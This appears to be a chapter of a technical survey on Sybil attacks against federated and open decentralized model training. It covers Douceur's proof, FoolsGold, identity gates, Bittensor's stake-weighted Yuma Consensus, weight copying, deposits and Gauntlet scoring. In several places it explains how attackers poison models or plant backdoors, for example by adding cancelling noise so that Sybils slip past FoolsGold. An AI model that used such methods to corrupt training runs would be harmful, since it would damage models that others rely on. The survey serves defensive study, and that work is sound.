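Robust rules, random committees and bans all limit what one identity can do, so they work only if attackers can't easily get more identities. A system can address this either by checking who joins or by letting anyone join and looking for identities that behave too much alike.

### What Douceur proved

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguishes an entity, a real party such as a person or company, from the identities it presents to others. An identity can be as simple as a cryptographic key, and anyone can create as many keys as they like. Without a trusted authority, two identities can directly prove they belong to different parties only by doing something one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Participants can also accept new identities that are vouched for by ones they have already accepted.

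Douceur proved that both methods have gaps:

- A party with ρ times the minimum resources can pass as ρ parties (rounded down).
- If the tests take place at different times, one party can pass any number of them by reusing the same resources.
- If q accepted identities are enough to vouch for a newcomer, q hostile parties can vouch for any number of false ones. With q = 3, a single attacker can do this if it has four times the minimum resources.
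- If honest participants don't coordinate when they run their tests, even a party with minimum resources can get several identities accepted. With 100 honest participants and q = 10, it can get ten.

To close these gaps, everyone would need nearly equal resources, all identities would have to be tested at the same moment, and each newcomer would need more identities to vouch for it than there are attackers. Douceur considers this unrealistic for a large system. Many systems that seem to manage without an authority depend on a hidden one. For example, limiting each internet address to one identity depends on whoever allocates the addresses.

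Sybil attacks undo every honest-majority guarantee in an open system, because nobody can verify how many parties are behind the identities being counted. In the default setup of *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), attackers control 20 of 50 participants, which a median can in principle withstand. Each of the 20 then creates five fake participants, giving the attackers 120 of 150 identities.

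The proof does not rule out making identities expensive. A guarantee that tolerates just under half of all identities being malicious would then hold unless an attacker could pay for as many identities as there are honest participants.

### How FoolsGold uses similarity

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, tried to do without any limit on identities. They assumed that an attacker could get past account checks and create far more identities than there are honest participants. Sybils that pursue one goal should send similar updates, while honest participants with different data should not. Their defense, FoolsGold, therefore gives less weight to participants that resemble each other:

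1. It adds up all of participant i's updates so far to get a history, H_i.
2. For each pair, it computes c_ij, the cosine of the angle between H_i and H_j. This is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. It finds v_i, participant i's highest similarity to anyone else.
4. If v_j is greater than v_i, it multiplies c_ij by v_i/v_j. This protects an honest participant that happens to resemble a Sybil.
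5. It sets a_i = 1 − (the largest remaining c_ij), then divides every a_i by the largest one.
6. It computes

weight_i = κ(ln(a_i/(1 − a_i)) + 0.5),

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Here κ is a setting, usually 1, and not the robustness coefficient.

Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.3 to an honest participant. Step 4 reduces the honest participant's similarity to 0.3 × 0.3/0.95 = 0.09, so its score is 0.91, while each Sybil's score is 0.05. Rescaling changes these scores to 1 and 0.055. The last formula gives full weight to scores above about 0.62 and no weight to scores below 0.38, so the honest participant's update counts fully and the Sybils' updates are ignored.

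The cutoff at zero matters because even tiny weights add up across enough identities. In one test, 990 Sybils joined ten honest participants and tried to make a digit classifier read 1s as 7s. FoolsGold stopped them, but the attack succeeded when Fung and colleagues removed the last formula. Without a defense, two Sybils were enough to make the model misread 96.2% of 1s, because only one honest participant had examples of that digit.

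FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because there were no other attackers with similar updates. It also needs access to each participant's updates, so it doesn't work with encryption that reveals only their sum. Comparing every pair among 1,000 participants takes 499,500 comparisons. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) presents SybilWall, a variant for networks without a server, partly to avoid making so many comparisons.

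### Sybils that disguise themselves

An attacker can make its updates look different without changing their combined effect. To submit the same malicious update, a, twice, it can send a + ζ from one identity and a − ζ from another, where ζ is random noise that cancels when the updates are added. This method defeated FoolsGold when FoolsGold compared updates across all the model's parameters, many of which were irrelevant to the task, but failed when FoolsGold compared only the most important 10% or fewer, because noise in those parameters would interfere with the attack.

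A more patient attacker tracks the similarity between its identities and sends poisoned updates only while that similarity is low. Fung and colleagues estimate that an attacker who keeps the similarity below 0.01 needs at least ten Sybils for each honest participant that opposes the attack. This makes the attack harder, but not by much if identities are free to create.

### Ten hospitals and up to 15 Sybils

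*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* compares FoolsGold with several robust rules and an identity check. It divides 546,028 admissions from one hospital system among ten simulated hospitals, which train a small model to predict deaths in hospital. In different runs, 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils take part from round 10 of 50. The robust rules use the true number of Sybils, which a real operator would not know.

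The table shows results for Sybils that trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. The measure, AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Defense | 5 Sybils (33%) | 10 Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Norm clipping | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.88 | 0.19 |
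| Trimmed mean | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Krum | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Identity gate with plain average | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The robust rules worked when Sybils were a minority of participants and failed when they reached half, as expected from the rules' theory. The same happened when all the Sybils sent one identical random vector. Norm clipping tolerated slightly more Sybils in that test, because the random vectors were much longer than honest updates, but it failed with 15. FoolsGold still had an AUC of 0.89 with 15 Sybils.

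FoolsGold failed when each Sybil added its own noise to the shared vector. With noise as strong as the vector, the similarity between Sybils fell to about 0.5, lower than that between honest hospitals, which were all learning the same task. If the hospitals have a similarity of 0.9, for example, their scores are 0.1 and the Sybils' are 0.5. Rescaling turns these into 0.2 and 1, which gives the Sybils full weight and the hospitals none. In the experiment, five Sybils held all the weight by round 26, and the AUC ended at 0.46.

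No single noise level defeated every rule. Ten Sybils with strong noise defeated FoolsGold but not Krum. Krum failed against ten identical Sybils, which FoolsGold stopped. An attacker who knows which rule is in use can choose a noise level to defeat it.

FoolsGold is also a poor fit for open pretraining runs where participants all draw text from a common pool, because it penalizes honest participants whose updates are similar. Fung and colleagues found that it still worked when honest participants had similar data, but the Sybils in that test did not try to make their updates look different.

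### What the identity gate assumes

The identity gate filters updates by sender rather than by content. A trusted issuer, such as a licensing board, checks that a hospital is real and signs a credential for its key. In each round, the hospital records a fingerprint of its update on a blockchain, which accepts fingerprints only from credentialed keys. The server then combines only updates that match an accepted fingerprint.

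The gate rejected all 15,785 fingerprints that Sybils submitted during training, and the AUC stayed at about 0.87 for every number and type of Sybil tested. This follows from the design, since no Sybil had a credential. The experiment shows that the software enforces the credential requirement, but not how hard it would be to obtain a credential by fraud.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

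- The issuer is honest and nobody has stolen its signing key.
- The signatures and fingerprints are secure.
- The blockchain records valid transactions and nobody can alter them.
- The server combines exactly the updates that the gate admitted.

The gate also can't stop a real hospital from poisoning the model. When the largest hospital reversed its outcomes, the average AUC fell to 0.75 with plain averaging, and when the two largest did, it fell to 0.41. Using the median instead of plain averaging after the gate kept the AUC at 0.89 in both cases. The two defenses work well together because the gate keeps out fake hospitals, which would defeat the median if they were the majority.

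Ordinary digital certificates, checked by the server, would exclude Sybils as well as the blockchain does, at almost no cost. Recording fingerprints for ten hospitals costs about $28 per round on Ethereum's main network, or $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The blockchain does give the hospitals a public record of who took part, so they don't have to rely on the server operator's account.

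### The gate at Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B shows how an identity gate works in a live run with strangers. Its software, Agora, includes a central service called the Authorizer, which Avraham and colleagues describe as a "single admission and trust authority". It can check four things before a machine joins:

- capability, meaning enough memory and a fast enough connection
- integrity, meaning an unmodified copy of the software
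- reachability, meaning that other participants can connect to the machine
- accountability, meaning an authenticated account that the operator can ban

A machine that passes receives a signed credential with an expiry time. Other participants check the signature themselves and reject any machine without a signed credential, so the Authorizer doesn't have to approve each connection. The Authorizer can remove a participant by not renewing its credential.

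Pluralis, the company behind the run, also let outsiders hold only the five middle stages of the model. The company's own machines ran the first and last stages and did all the averaging within each stage. Each middle stage had four company machines and about 12 outside ones.

"Open to applicants" would describe the Agora run more accurately than "permissionless", the word used in the report's title. The run was permissionless in the sense that anyone with suitable hardware could apply and Pluralis didn't know many of the contributors, but participants still needed permission to join. The run admitted about 60 outside machines at a time, and 404 of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join never got in, mostly because the run was full. The Authorizer also chose which stage each machine would work on. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific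 Pluralis nodes".

The Authorizer is the kind of central authority that Douceur's result requires, but it was not set up to limit each party to one identity. The 330 machines belonged to 176 operators, so it was normal for an operator to have several. Avraham and colleagues describe no check that different accounts belong to different people.

The capability check does make Sybils more expensive, because each identity needs a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory and has to keep processing data after it joins. At the $1.21 an hour that Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate for a participant's machine, ten identities would cost about $290 a day, which a determined attacker could afford. The attacker wouldn't need a majority to do damage, because Agora combines the copies of each stage with a weighted average rather than a robust rule. Agora also bases the weights on the number of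 examples each machine reports having processed, which modified software could exaggerate.

### What can a software check prove?

An integrity check is weak on a computer that the operator doesn't control. Avraham and colleagues do not explain how their integrity check works. If the software reports a fingerprint of its own code, a modified version can report the original's fingerprint. This kind of check catches outdated copies and careless changes, but not a skilled attacker. An attacker could also join with the genuine software and modify it later.

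Special hardware can provide stronger evidence. Some processors contain a secret key that the owner cannot read, and use it to sign a statement of which program is running. The operator still has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted a key. Fung and colleagues add that trusted code can still process poisoned data. Poisoned data is less of a concern in Pluralis-8B's middle stages, where contributors receive their inputs from the system and don't choose the training text.

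Once a machine has joined, Pluralis can't directly confirm that it is doing its assigned work. Pluralis sees only what the machine reports and what other participants observe. Keeping outsiders in the middle stages doesn't solve this, because the attacker in Ersoy and colleagues' study planted a backdoor from a middle stage.

### Other ways to limit identities

Certificates suit hospitals because hospitals already have licenses from public authorities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this. No authority keeps a list of people with spare graphics cards, so an open run would have to use another method.

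| Method | How an attacker gets more identities | Burden on honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | deceives or bribes the issuer, or sets up shell organizations | must reveal who they are to the issuer |
| Proof of personhood | pays or tricks real people | must provide biometrics or documents, or attend in person |
| Invitations | gets a few identities accepted, which invite the rest | need contacts among existing members |
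| Computing tests | buys or rents more processors | must spend time and energy on puzzles |

Proof of personhood tries to give every human exactly one credential. Some systems scan each person's irises and reject anyone already enrolled. Another design has everyone attend a gathering at the same hour and gives each attendee one credential. This comes close to meeting Douceur's conditions, because each person has one body and can't be in two places at once.

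Limiting each person to one identity suits voting better than training. If each person has equal influence, someone who contributes 100 machines counts no more than someone who contributes one, and much of the contributed computing power goes to waste. If influence depends on the number of machines, the limit no longer prevents one person from dominating.

Invitation systems build a graph of who vouched for whom. An attacker can get around a simple quota on invitations. If each member may invite two others, one attacker can invite two Sybils, which invite four more, and after ten generations the attacker has 2,046 Sybils. The graph can still help, because the Sybils have few links to honest members, and an operator can remove the whole branch once one identity misbehaves. Removing the branch would also cut off any honest people the attacker invited.

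Computing tests require processor time for each identity. *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning* (Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie, 2025) proposes a defense in which every participant must solve a new puzzle with every update. Repeating the test each round closes Douceur's second gap, because an attacker has to keep all its identities working at once. The steps of one puzzle can't run in parallel, but an attacker can still solve 64 puzzles at the same time on 64 processors. The defense therefore assumes a cap on the attacker's computing power.

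To spare honest participants, the system makes the puzzle easier after each accepted update and harder after each rejected one. After Φ accepted updates in a row, the difficulty is the original multiplied by

((T − α)/(T − 1))^Φ,

where T is the number of rounds and α limits how far an attacker can exploit the discount. With T = 100 and α = 2, a participant accepted in 99 rounds faces a puzzle 37% as hard as the original. An attacker who can afford 20 identities at the start could behave well, collect the discount and add more, but would end with at most 40.

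Mosqueda González and colleagues tested the underlying defense on a spam filter with 100 participants, 33 of them hostile. It kept performance near normal in most tests. But neither it nor two rival defenses, including SybilWall, could stop Sybils that each trained separately on reversed labels. The MultiKrum rule behind it was set to tolerate 40 attackers, so a limit on identities would not have helped. (Open runs can also use training itself as the test, by giving each identity different data and checking that it used them.)

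### Bought identities and real colluders

None of these methods can verify that the person using a credential is the one who passed the check. If people rented out verified identities for $50 each, outnumbering 1,000 honest participants would cost about $50,000, while outnumbering the roughly 17 in a round of Covenant-72B would cost about $900. Identity checks therefore protect small runs the least.

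Short-lived credentials help against theft only if renewal requires something the thief lacks. If the stolen key is enough to renew, the thief keeps access until the owner or operator notices. A fresh face or iris scan at each renewal would be harder to steal, but a person renting out their identity could take the scan themselves.

Even a perfect identity check admits real people who collude, and only a robust rule can limit what they do. Identity checks can still deter them. A licensed hospital risks its reputation and license, whereas someone using an anonymous account in a training run risks little unless the operator also requires a deposit.

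Stricter identity checks shut out more people. Some have no documents or refuse to give biometric data, and others may face danger if their participation becomes known. Zero-knowledge proofs can reduce the loss of privacy by letting someone show that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. But if an operator can't recognize a returning participant, it can't enforce a ban. One compromise is to derive from each credential a pseudonym that stays the same throughout a run but changes between runs. The operator can then ban the pseudonym without learning the person's name. The hospital study was released with code for zero-knowledge membership proofs but did not evaluate it.

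## Does weighting votes by stake stop Sybil attacks?

Weighting votes by stake prevents anyone from gaining votes by creating fake identities, without requiring identity checks. Stake is money, usually in a network's own cryptocurrency, that a participant locks up in return for voting weight. If each token carries one vote, someone with 100 tokens has 100 votes whether they use one name or a hundred.

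Weighting votes by stake works only if influence is exactly proportional to stake. If influence grows more slowly than stake, a holder can gain votes by splitting their stake across several identities. If it grows faster, several holders can gain votes by merging their stakes.

Blockchains such as Algorand adopted stake weighting to resist Sybil attacks, according to *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (2025). Older agreement protocols gave each validator one vote, which was safe only when everyone knew who the validators were. Stake-weighted versions require agreement from validators with two-thirds of the total weight.

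Weighting votes by stake replaces the assumption that most identities are honest with the assumption that honest parties hold most of the stake. An attacker who can afford a majority of the stake needs no fake identities, and may not have to buy the whole majority. Many networks let token holders delegate their stake to a validator in return for part of its income, so a popular validator votes with stake it doesn't own. An attacker can also bribe validators. In experiments from *Competition, Collusion, and Corruption* (2026), attackers tried to profit by manipulating the order of a blockchain's transactions. One hostile validator that bribed three honest ones succeeded 66.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% for four hostile validators. On another blockchain protocol, the same bribes made no difference.

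### How Yuma Consensus works

Bittensor is the largest network to apply stake weighting to AI. It consists of marketplaces called subnets, each for one kind of AI work, and pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. Covenant-72B's developers trained their model on one subnet, using a scoring system called Gauntlet. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets in March 2026, each with up to 256 participants. Contributors, called miners, receive 41% of a subnet's new tokens. The validators that score their work receive another 41%, and the subnet's owner receives 18%.

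Validators often disagree for honest reasons, because they test contributors on different tasks. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes how the network combines their scores:

1. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the contributors.
2. For each contributor, the network finds the consensus score, which is the highest score w such that validators with at least half of the stake gave w or more.
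3. It lowers every score above the consensus to the consensus.
4. It adds up the lowered scores, weighted by stake, to get the contributor's rank. Contributors share their part of the tokens in proportion to rank.
5. It gives each validator a bond with the contributor, equal to the validator's share of that rank. Validators earn more from larger bonds with highly ranked contributors. Each new bond counts for only 10% of a running average, so sudden changes bring little immediate gain.

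Suppose five validators score one contributor as follows.

| Validator | Stake (%) | Score | Score after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 20 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | 15 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| E | 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Validators with 25% of the stake support a score of 0.9, and validators with 45% support at least 0.3. Only 0.2 has the support of at least half the stake, so it becomes the consensus and the contributor's rank. A stake-weighted average would have been 0.395. Clipping scores to the consensus also cuts the combined bonds of D and E from 57% to 25%. Most of the 0.9 that each of them gave this contributor is wasted, and they could have given it to others.

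Suppose D and E buy tokens from the others, so that the five stakes are 20, 15, 14, 31 and 20. Validators with 51% of the stake now support 0.9, so it becomes the consensus and the network clips nothing. The contributor's rank rises to 0.57, and D and E hold 80% of the bonds.

Clipping lowers scores that are above the consensus but does not raise scores that are below it. If A, B and C had given a good contributor 0.6 in the original example while D and E gave it 0, the consensus would still be 0.6. Bittensor is therefore right that a minority cannot lower an honest contributor's consensus score. But the zeros still count toward the contributor's rank, which falls from 0.6 to 0.45, so the contributor earns less.

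The rule also penalizes honest dissent. If C noticed a real improvement that A and B missed, the network would clip C's score too. Rewarding agreement can also make a false result look more reliable. In simulations from *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), coordinated false reports moved a model's score away from its original value and narrowed the confidence interval around it.

### When 40% of the stake is enough

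An attacker who starts with less than half of the stake can earn enough to pass half. Bittensor adds rewards to stake, so a group that earns more than its share of the rewards gains voting power in every round.

Bittensor simulated stake-weighted voting with 512 participants, 64 of them validators. The honest side had 60% of the stake, and the simulations measured how much of the useful work it had to do to keep that share. It had to do 60% of the work when validators on the same side gave identical scores, 67% when scores varied by 20% of their average, and 73% when they varied by 40%. The requirement rose because manipulation is harder to distinguish from ordinary disagreement when scores vary more.

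In what Bittensor calls a "40% stake + 30% utility attack", a group with 40% of the stake that does about 30% of the useful work can eventually gain a majority. Bittensor reports that real scores typically vary by 20% to 40%, so the weakness applies under normal conditions. However, this attack is much more expensive than registering fake accounts because the attacker has to do a lot of real work.

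### Who holds the stake?

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how concentrated stake was on 64 subnets, using 6.66 million daily records of 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to February 12, 2025. On the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. On more than half of the subnets, under 1% of wallets were enough for a majority. Concentration was lower on larger and older subnets.

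These percentages partly reflect who needs stake, since most wallets belonged to contributors, who don't vote. Among validators, the top 1% held a median of 66%, which is still very concentrated. The share of wallets is also an awkward measure of risk. Some subnets had more than 10,000 wallets over the period, so 1% could mean more than 100. One owner may have several wallets, and a large validator's wallet may hold tokens from thousands of delegators.

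Lui and Sun also calculated how strongly rewards correlated with stake and with performance. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 |
| Contributors | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

They conclude that rewards in Bittensor depend more on stake than on quality. Bittensor ties validators' rewards to stake by design. The evidence about contributors is weaker than it looks, because they measure performance by trust, which is the share of a contributor's score that remains after clipping. If every validator scores a contributor at 0.01, nothing is clipped, so the contributor has perfect trust but deserves little pay. We would therefore expect a weak correlation between trust and reward even if Bittensor paid contributors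 exactly according to quality.

Contributors' stake and rewards may also be correlated because rewards add to stake, not because stake increases rewards. Yuma's formula for a contributor's rank uses the validators' stakes but not the contributor's own.

Both authors work for FLock.io, which develops a competing platform. That platform also relies on stake, according to *AIArena* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which Lui co-wrote. The platform combines validators' scores in a stake-weighted average without clipping, which would give 0.395 in the example above. The measurements come from public records, but the competing interest is a reason to examine the interpretation closely.

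Bittensor has also changed since then. Until February 13, 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how much each subnet received. Each subnet now has its own token, and the market for these tokens determines its share. Within a subnet, a validator's voting weight is its stake in the subnet's token plus 0.18 times its stake in TAO. Learn Bittensor's *Root Proportion* gives the TAO holders' share as

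0.18 × TAO staked / (0.18 × TAO staked + supply of the subnet's token).

If 5 million TAO were staked, for example, TAO holders would have half of the weight when the subnet's supply was 900,000 tokens and 10% when it reached 8.1 million. Power therefore moves from established TAO holders to holders of the subnet's token. No one appears to have published a comparable measurement of concentration since the change.

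Buying a majority of the stake may not be very expensive. The subnet tokens were worth about $1.4 billion in total in March 2026, or $11 million per subnet on average. Half of an average subnet's tokens would be worth $5.5 million, but buying that many would drive up the price, and the attacker would need more to outvote TAO holders as well. After the attack, the attacker could sell the tokens for whatever they were then worth.

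Measuring stake also doesn't reveal other forms of control. Covenant AI, the developer of Covenant-72B, left Bittensor in April 2026. It alleged that co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). It also accused Steeves of suspending payments to its subnets, but he denied having the power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. TAO's price fell 15% on the news before partly recovering. Such a fall makes a majority of stake cheaper to buy when confidence in the network is already low.

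### Would a cap on large holders help?

Lui and Sun propose limiting the influence of large holders. They recalculated voting weights from the historical records, counting each wallet's stake only up to the 88th percentile. This raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1% or 2% to about 20%. Weighting votes by a power of stake, such as its square root, or by its logarithm made a majority two to three times harder to assemble.

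These calculations assume that nobody reacts. In practice, all of these rules bring back the gain from splitting.

| Voting weight | One holder of 100 tokens | A hundred holders of 1 token |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to stake | 100 | 100 |
| Square root of stake | 10 | 100 |
| Logarithm, ln(1 + stake) | 4.6 | 69.3 |
| Capped at 10 | 10 | 100 |

A holder of 100 tokens can open a hundred wallets. If each wallet's vote were capped at 10 tokens, splitting the tokens evenly across ten wallets would be enough to recover the holder's full weight.

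An attacker can also lower a percentile cap for everyone else by adding small wallets. Suppose 13 of 100 wallets hold 1,000 tokens each and the other 87 hold one. The 88th percentile is 1,000 tokens, so a cap set there affects nobody. If an attacker adds ten wallets with one token each, 97 of the 110 wallets hold one token, and the cap falls to one token, which gives every wallet an equal vote.

Bittensor's existing rules would make it harder to split stake across wallets but wouldn't prevent it. By default, only the 128 participants with the most stake in a subnet may act as validators, and Bittensor ignores stakes below a minimum, recently about 1,000 TAO or the equivalent. If votes were weighted by the square root of stake, someone with 100,000 TAO could still split it into 100 wallets of 1,000 and raise their total weight from 316 to 3,162. If those wallets were among the 128 largest,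 they would also take 100 of the 128 validator places.

*DICE* (2026), a design for customizing models, admits only validators whose stake is between a minimum and 1.5 times that minimum. A rich party can still register many validators within this range, so the design relies on honest validators holding more than two-thirds of the total stake. Caps reduce a rich party's power only if each wallet belongs to a different person, which brings back the need for identity checks.

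Rewarding long commitments avoids this problem. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* describes a proposal to decide who owns a subnet by multiplying stake by how long holders lock it up. Two wallets with 50 tokens each, locked for a year, would count the same as one wallet with 100 tokens locked for the same time, so splitting stake gains nothing. But a rich party willing to lock up its tokens for long enough would still win ownership.

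### Copying other validators' scores

Yuma rewards validators for agreeing with each other, and their scores are public, so a validator can skip the work, calculate the consensus from everyone else's latest scores and submit that. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* acknowledges that many large validators did this and earned more per token than any honest validator, because honest scores always differ somewhat from the consensus.

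Copying also weakens the protection that a majority of stake is supposed to provide. If copiers hold more than half of the stake and repeat the last consensus, no other score can get enough support to replace it. A contributor's score would then stay the same even if every other validator noticed that the contributor's work had become worthless.

Bittensor addresses this by hiding new scores until they are out of date, a method called commit-reveal. Validators submit encrypted scores, which the network automatically decrypts after a set number of rounds of about 72 minutes each. In an earlier version, validators revealed their own scores and could withhold them if they differed from other validators' scores. The automatic version removes that choice, but it is off unless the subnet's owner turns it on, as Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains.

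The method works only if contributors' scores change quickly enough. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the organization behind the network, simulated a copier with 5% of the stake using real scores from 30 subnets. On 20 of them, a long enough delay reduced the copier's return per token below the median validator's, but on the other ten, no delay of up to about a day did.

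Even where the delay worked, the copier did better than it would have by delegating its tokens to an honest validator, which typically keeps 18% of the income. The simulation also left out the money that copiers save by not evaluating anyone. Longer delays also hurt new contributors, who wait longer for recognition and may lose their place before their scores count.

Hiding scores doesn't stop collusion, since members of a group can agree on their scores in private. For work with no objectively correct score, such as generated images, Opentensor suggests rewarding validators by a different formula:

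payment = agreement on the same contributor − agreement on different contributors.

Two validators that rate every contributor as good agree perfectly whether they score the same contributor or different ones, so they earn nothing. But one party running two validators could submit the same random scores from both. The validators would always agree on the same contributor and agree less often on different ones, so the party would get paid without evaluating anything.

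### When does losing a deposit deter?

Yuma's penalty reduces a validator's bonds and future income. Bittensor calls this "slashing", a term that usually means taking away part of a deposit, but the formulas leave the validator's staked tokens untouched. A system that does take deposits deters a rational attacker if

chance of a check × chance that the check detects cheating × deposit ≥ gain from cheating.

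Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, apply this to a market in which strangers run AI models for pay. The system holds back each worker's earnings for seven days and keeps them all if it catches the worker cheating. Someone who does 200 jobs a day has 1,400 payments at risk. If cheating on a job gains at most one payment and checks detect 90% of cheating, the system needs to check only one job in 1,260. Lin and Zhang recommend doubling this rate for safety, or about one check every three days for this worker.

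A new identity has no earnings at risk, so the system checks its first jobs much more often. An identity doing 200 jobs a day would need about 16 checks before a full week's earnings were at stake. An attacker who keeps returning under new names faces these frequent checks each time.

False accusations limit the approach. Larger deposits allow fewer checks, but an honest worker then loses more from each false accusation. The two effects cancel, and the honest worker's expected loss, as a share of income, is at least the false accusation rate divided by the detection rate. To keep this loss below 1% when checks detect 90% of cheating, fewer than 0.9% of checks on honest work can lead to an accusation.

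Deposits are a much weaker deterrent to poisoning. A worker who substitutes a cheaper model gains less than the price of the job, but a backdoor could be worth far more than any payment for training. If a backdoor were worth $1 million to an attacker, and the system checked 1% of updates and detected half of the backdoors it checked, the deposit would have to be $200 million to deter the attack. If the checks cannot detect the backdoor, no deposit will deter the attacker.

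The penalty also depends on who judges the offense. *PolyLink* (2025) takes a fixed share of a validator's remaining stake each time its scores are too far from the median. This works if fewer than a third of validators are malicious. If attackers controlled the median, honest validators would lose stake instead. Attackers with enough influence over the blockchain may also block the transactions that would take their deposits, a possibility modeled in *Too Late to Slash* (2026).

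Bittensor is moving toward deposits for contributors. *The V437 Upgrade* (2026) lets a subnet lock up part of a new contributor's registration fee as a bond instead of destroying it. Subnets can also publish a required deposit, and Bittensor suggests that validators enforce it by refusing to score contributors who haven't paid. A required deposit ties up more money per identity. But if contributors eventually get the bond back, a patient Sybil attacker pays less than if the fee were destroyed.

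### Splitting to protect a deposit

Fake identities can become useful again when a system punishes attackers by confiscating their deposits. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) studies restaking, in which validators use the same stake to secure several services at once. For example, an attacker might have 200 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and need 100 to attack a service. If the penalty is the attacking identity's entire stake, the attacker can put the other 100 ETH under another name and lose only half of its money.

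Chitra and colleagues consider two rules that take only part of the attacker's stake. The marginal rule takes from each identity only the stake that the attack needed to succeed. The multiplicative rule takes the same fraction of every attacking identity's stake. That fraction is the stake needed for the attack divided by the total stake that took part. The table shows how much ETH the attacker would lose.

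| Penalty | One identity with 200 | One attacks with 100, one stays out | Two attack with 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire stake | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Marginal | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Multiplicative | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The marginal rule fails when both identities attack, because either could have succeeded alone. Neither was necessary, so the attacker loses nothing. The multiplicative rule works in this example, but when an attack involves several services, the attacker may still gain by keeping some stake out of it. Chitra and colleagues prove that no penalty rule for restaking can always prevent both kinds of splitting.

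Deposits can still deter an attack if the minimum required stake is worth more than the attack would gain. When the penalty is the entire stake, splitting protects only the money that the attack didn't need, and the attacker still loses 100 ETH. The theorem doesn't apply to Yuma Consensus, which takes no deposits, although Bittensor's validators do use the same TAO stake in many subnets.

### Paying only for usable results

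*Game of Coding* (Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) presents an approach that can work even when most participants are hostile. It assumes that attackers want to be paid. A data collector who needs a calculation done sends it to several participants and pays only if their answers are close enough together to use. The collector announces in advance how close the answers must be, and attackers choose theirs accordingly.

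Suppose the correct answer is 10 and an honest participant returns a number between 9 and 11 because its calculation is slightly imprecise. The collector accepts the answers if the highest and lowest are at most 3 apart, then uses their midpoint. If an attacker sends 100, the collector rejects the answers and the attacker gets nothing. If it sends 13, the collector accepts only when the honest answer is at least 10, or about half the time. If it sends 12, the collector always accepts and the result is off by 1 on average, so an attacker that cares enough about payment will choose 12.

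Extra identities don't help the attacker in this example. A hundred attackers that all send 12 produce the same midpoint as one, and sending a higher number would again risk rejection. Nodehi and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which adding hostile participants leaves the outcome unchanged. The earlier *Game of Coding* (2024) studies the case with only one honest participant. The 2025 conference paper *Game of Coding* shows that adding honest participants doesn't always improve the result for the collector.

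The attacker's payoff in this model depends on the size of the error and how often the collector accepts, so the theorem covers influence over the result. A system that paid each identity separately would still give people a reason to register more. The original analysis assumed that the collector knows how much the attacker values money compared with causing errors. *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (2025) removes this assumption.

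The method does not protect against an attacker that doesn't want the payment. A saboteur can send 100 every time, and the collector will never accept a result. In a training run, one such participant could stop all progress unless the organizer could identify and exclude it. A backdoor attacker might want the payment and still do harm.

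## How do open training runs test strangers' updates?

An organizer with trusted data can test an update by applying it to a copy of the model and checking whether the predictions improve. Cong Xie, Oluwasanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta used this idea in Zeno, a defense from 2018. The server measures how much each update lowers the loss on a small trusted sample, subtracts a penalty for the update's length, and averages the updates with the highest scores. Because the server uses trusted data to choose updates, Zeno can work even when most participants are Byzantine. Instead of measuring the loss, the server in FLTrust, from 2020, computes its own update from trusted data and gives other updates more weight the more closely their direction matches.

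Open pretraining runs suit this approach because the organizer already has the training text. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) presents Gauntlet, a scoring system for runs on Bittensor that anyone can join without approval. Its scores determine who gets paid and whose updates enter the model.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

A validator tests an update Δ by computing

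loss score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where θ is the current model, D is a random sample of the training text, L is the loss and β is the size of the step. If the loss is 3.000 before the step and 2.998 after it, the score is 0.002. A harmful update gets a negative score. The validator uses a smaller step than the real training step because a single participant's update is noisier than an average of many, and larger steps gave inconsistent rankings.

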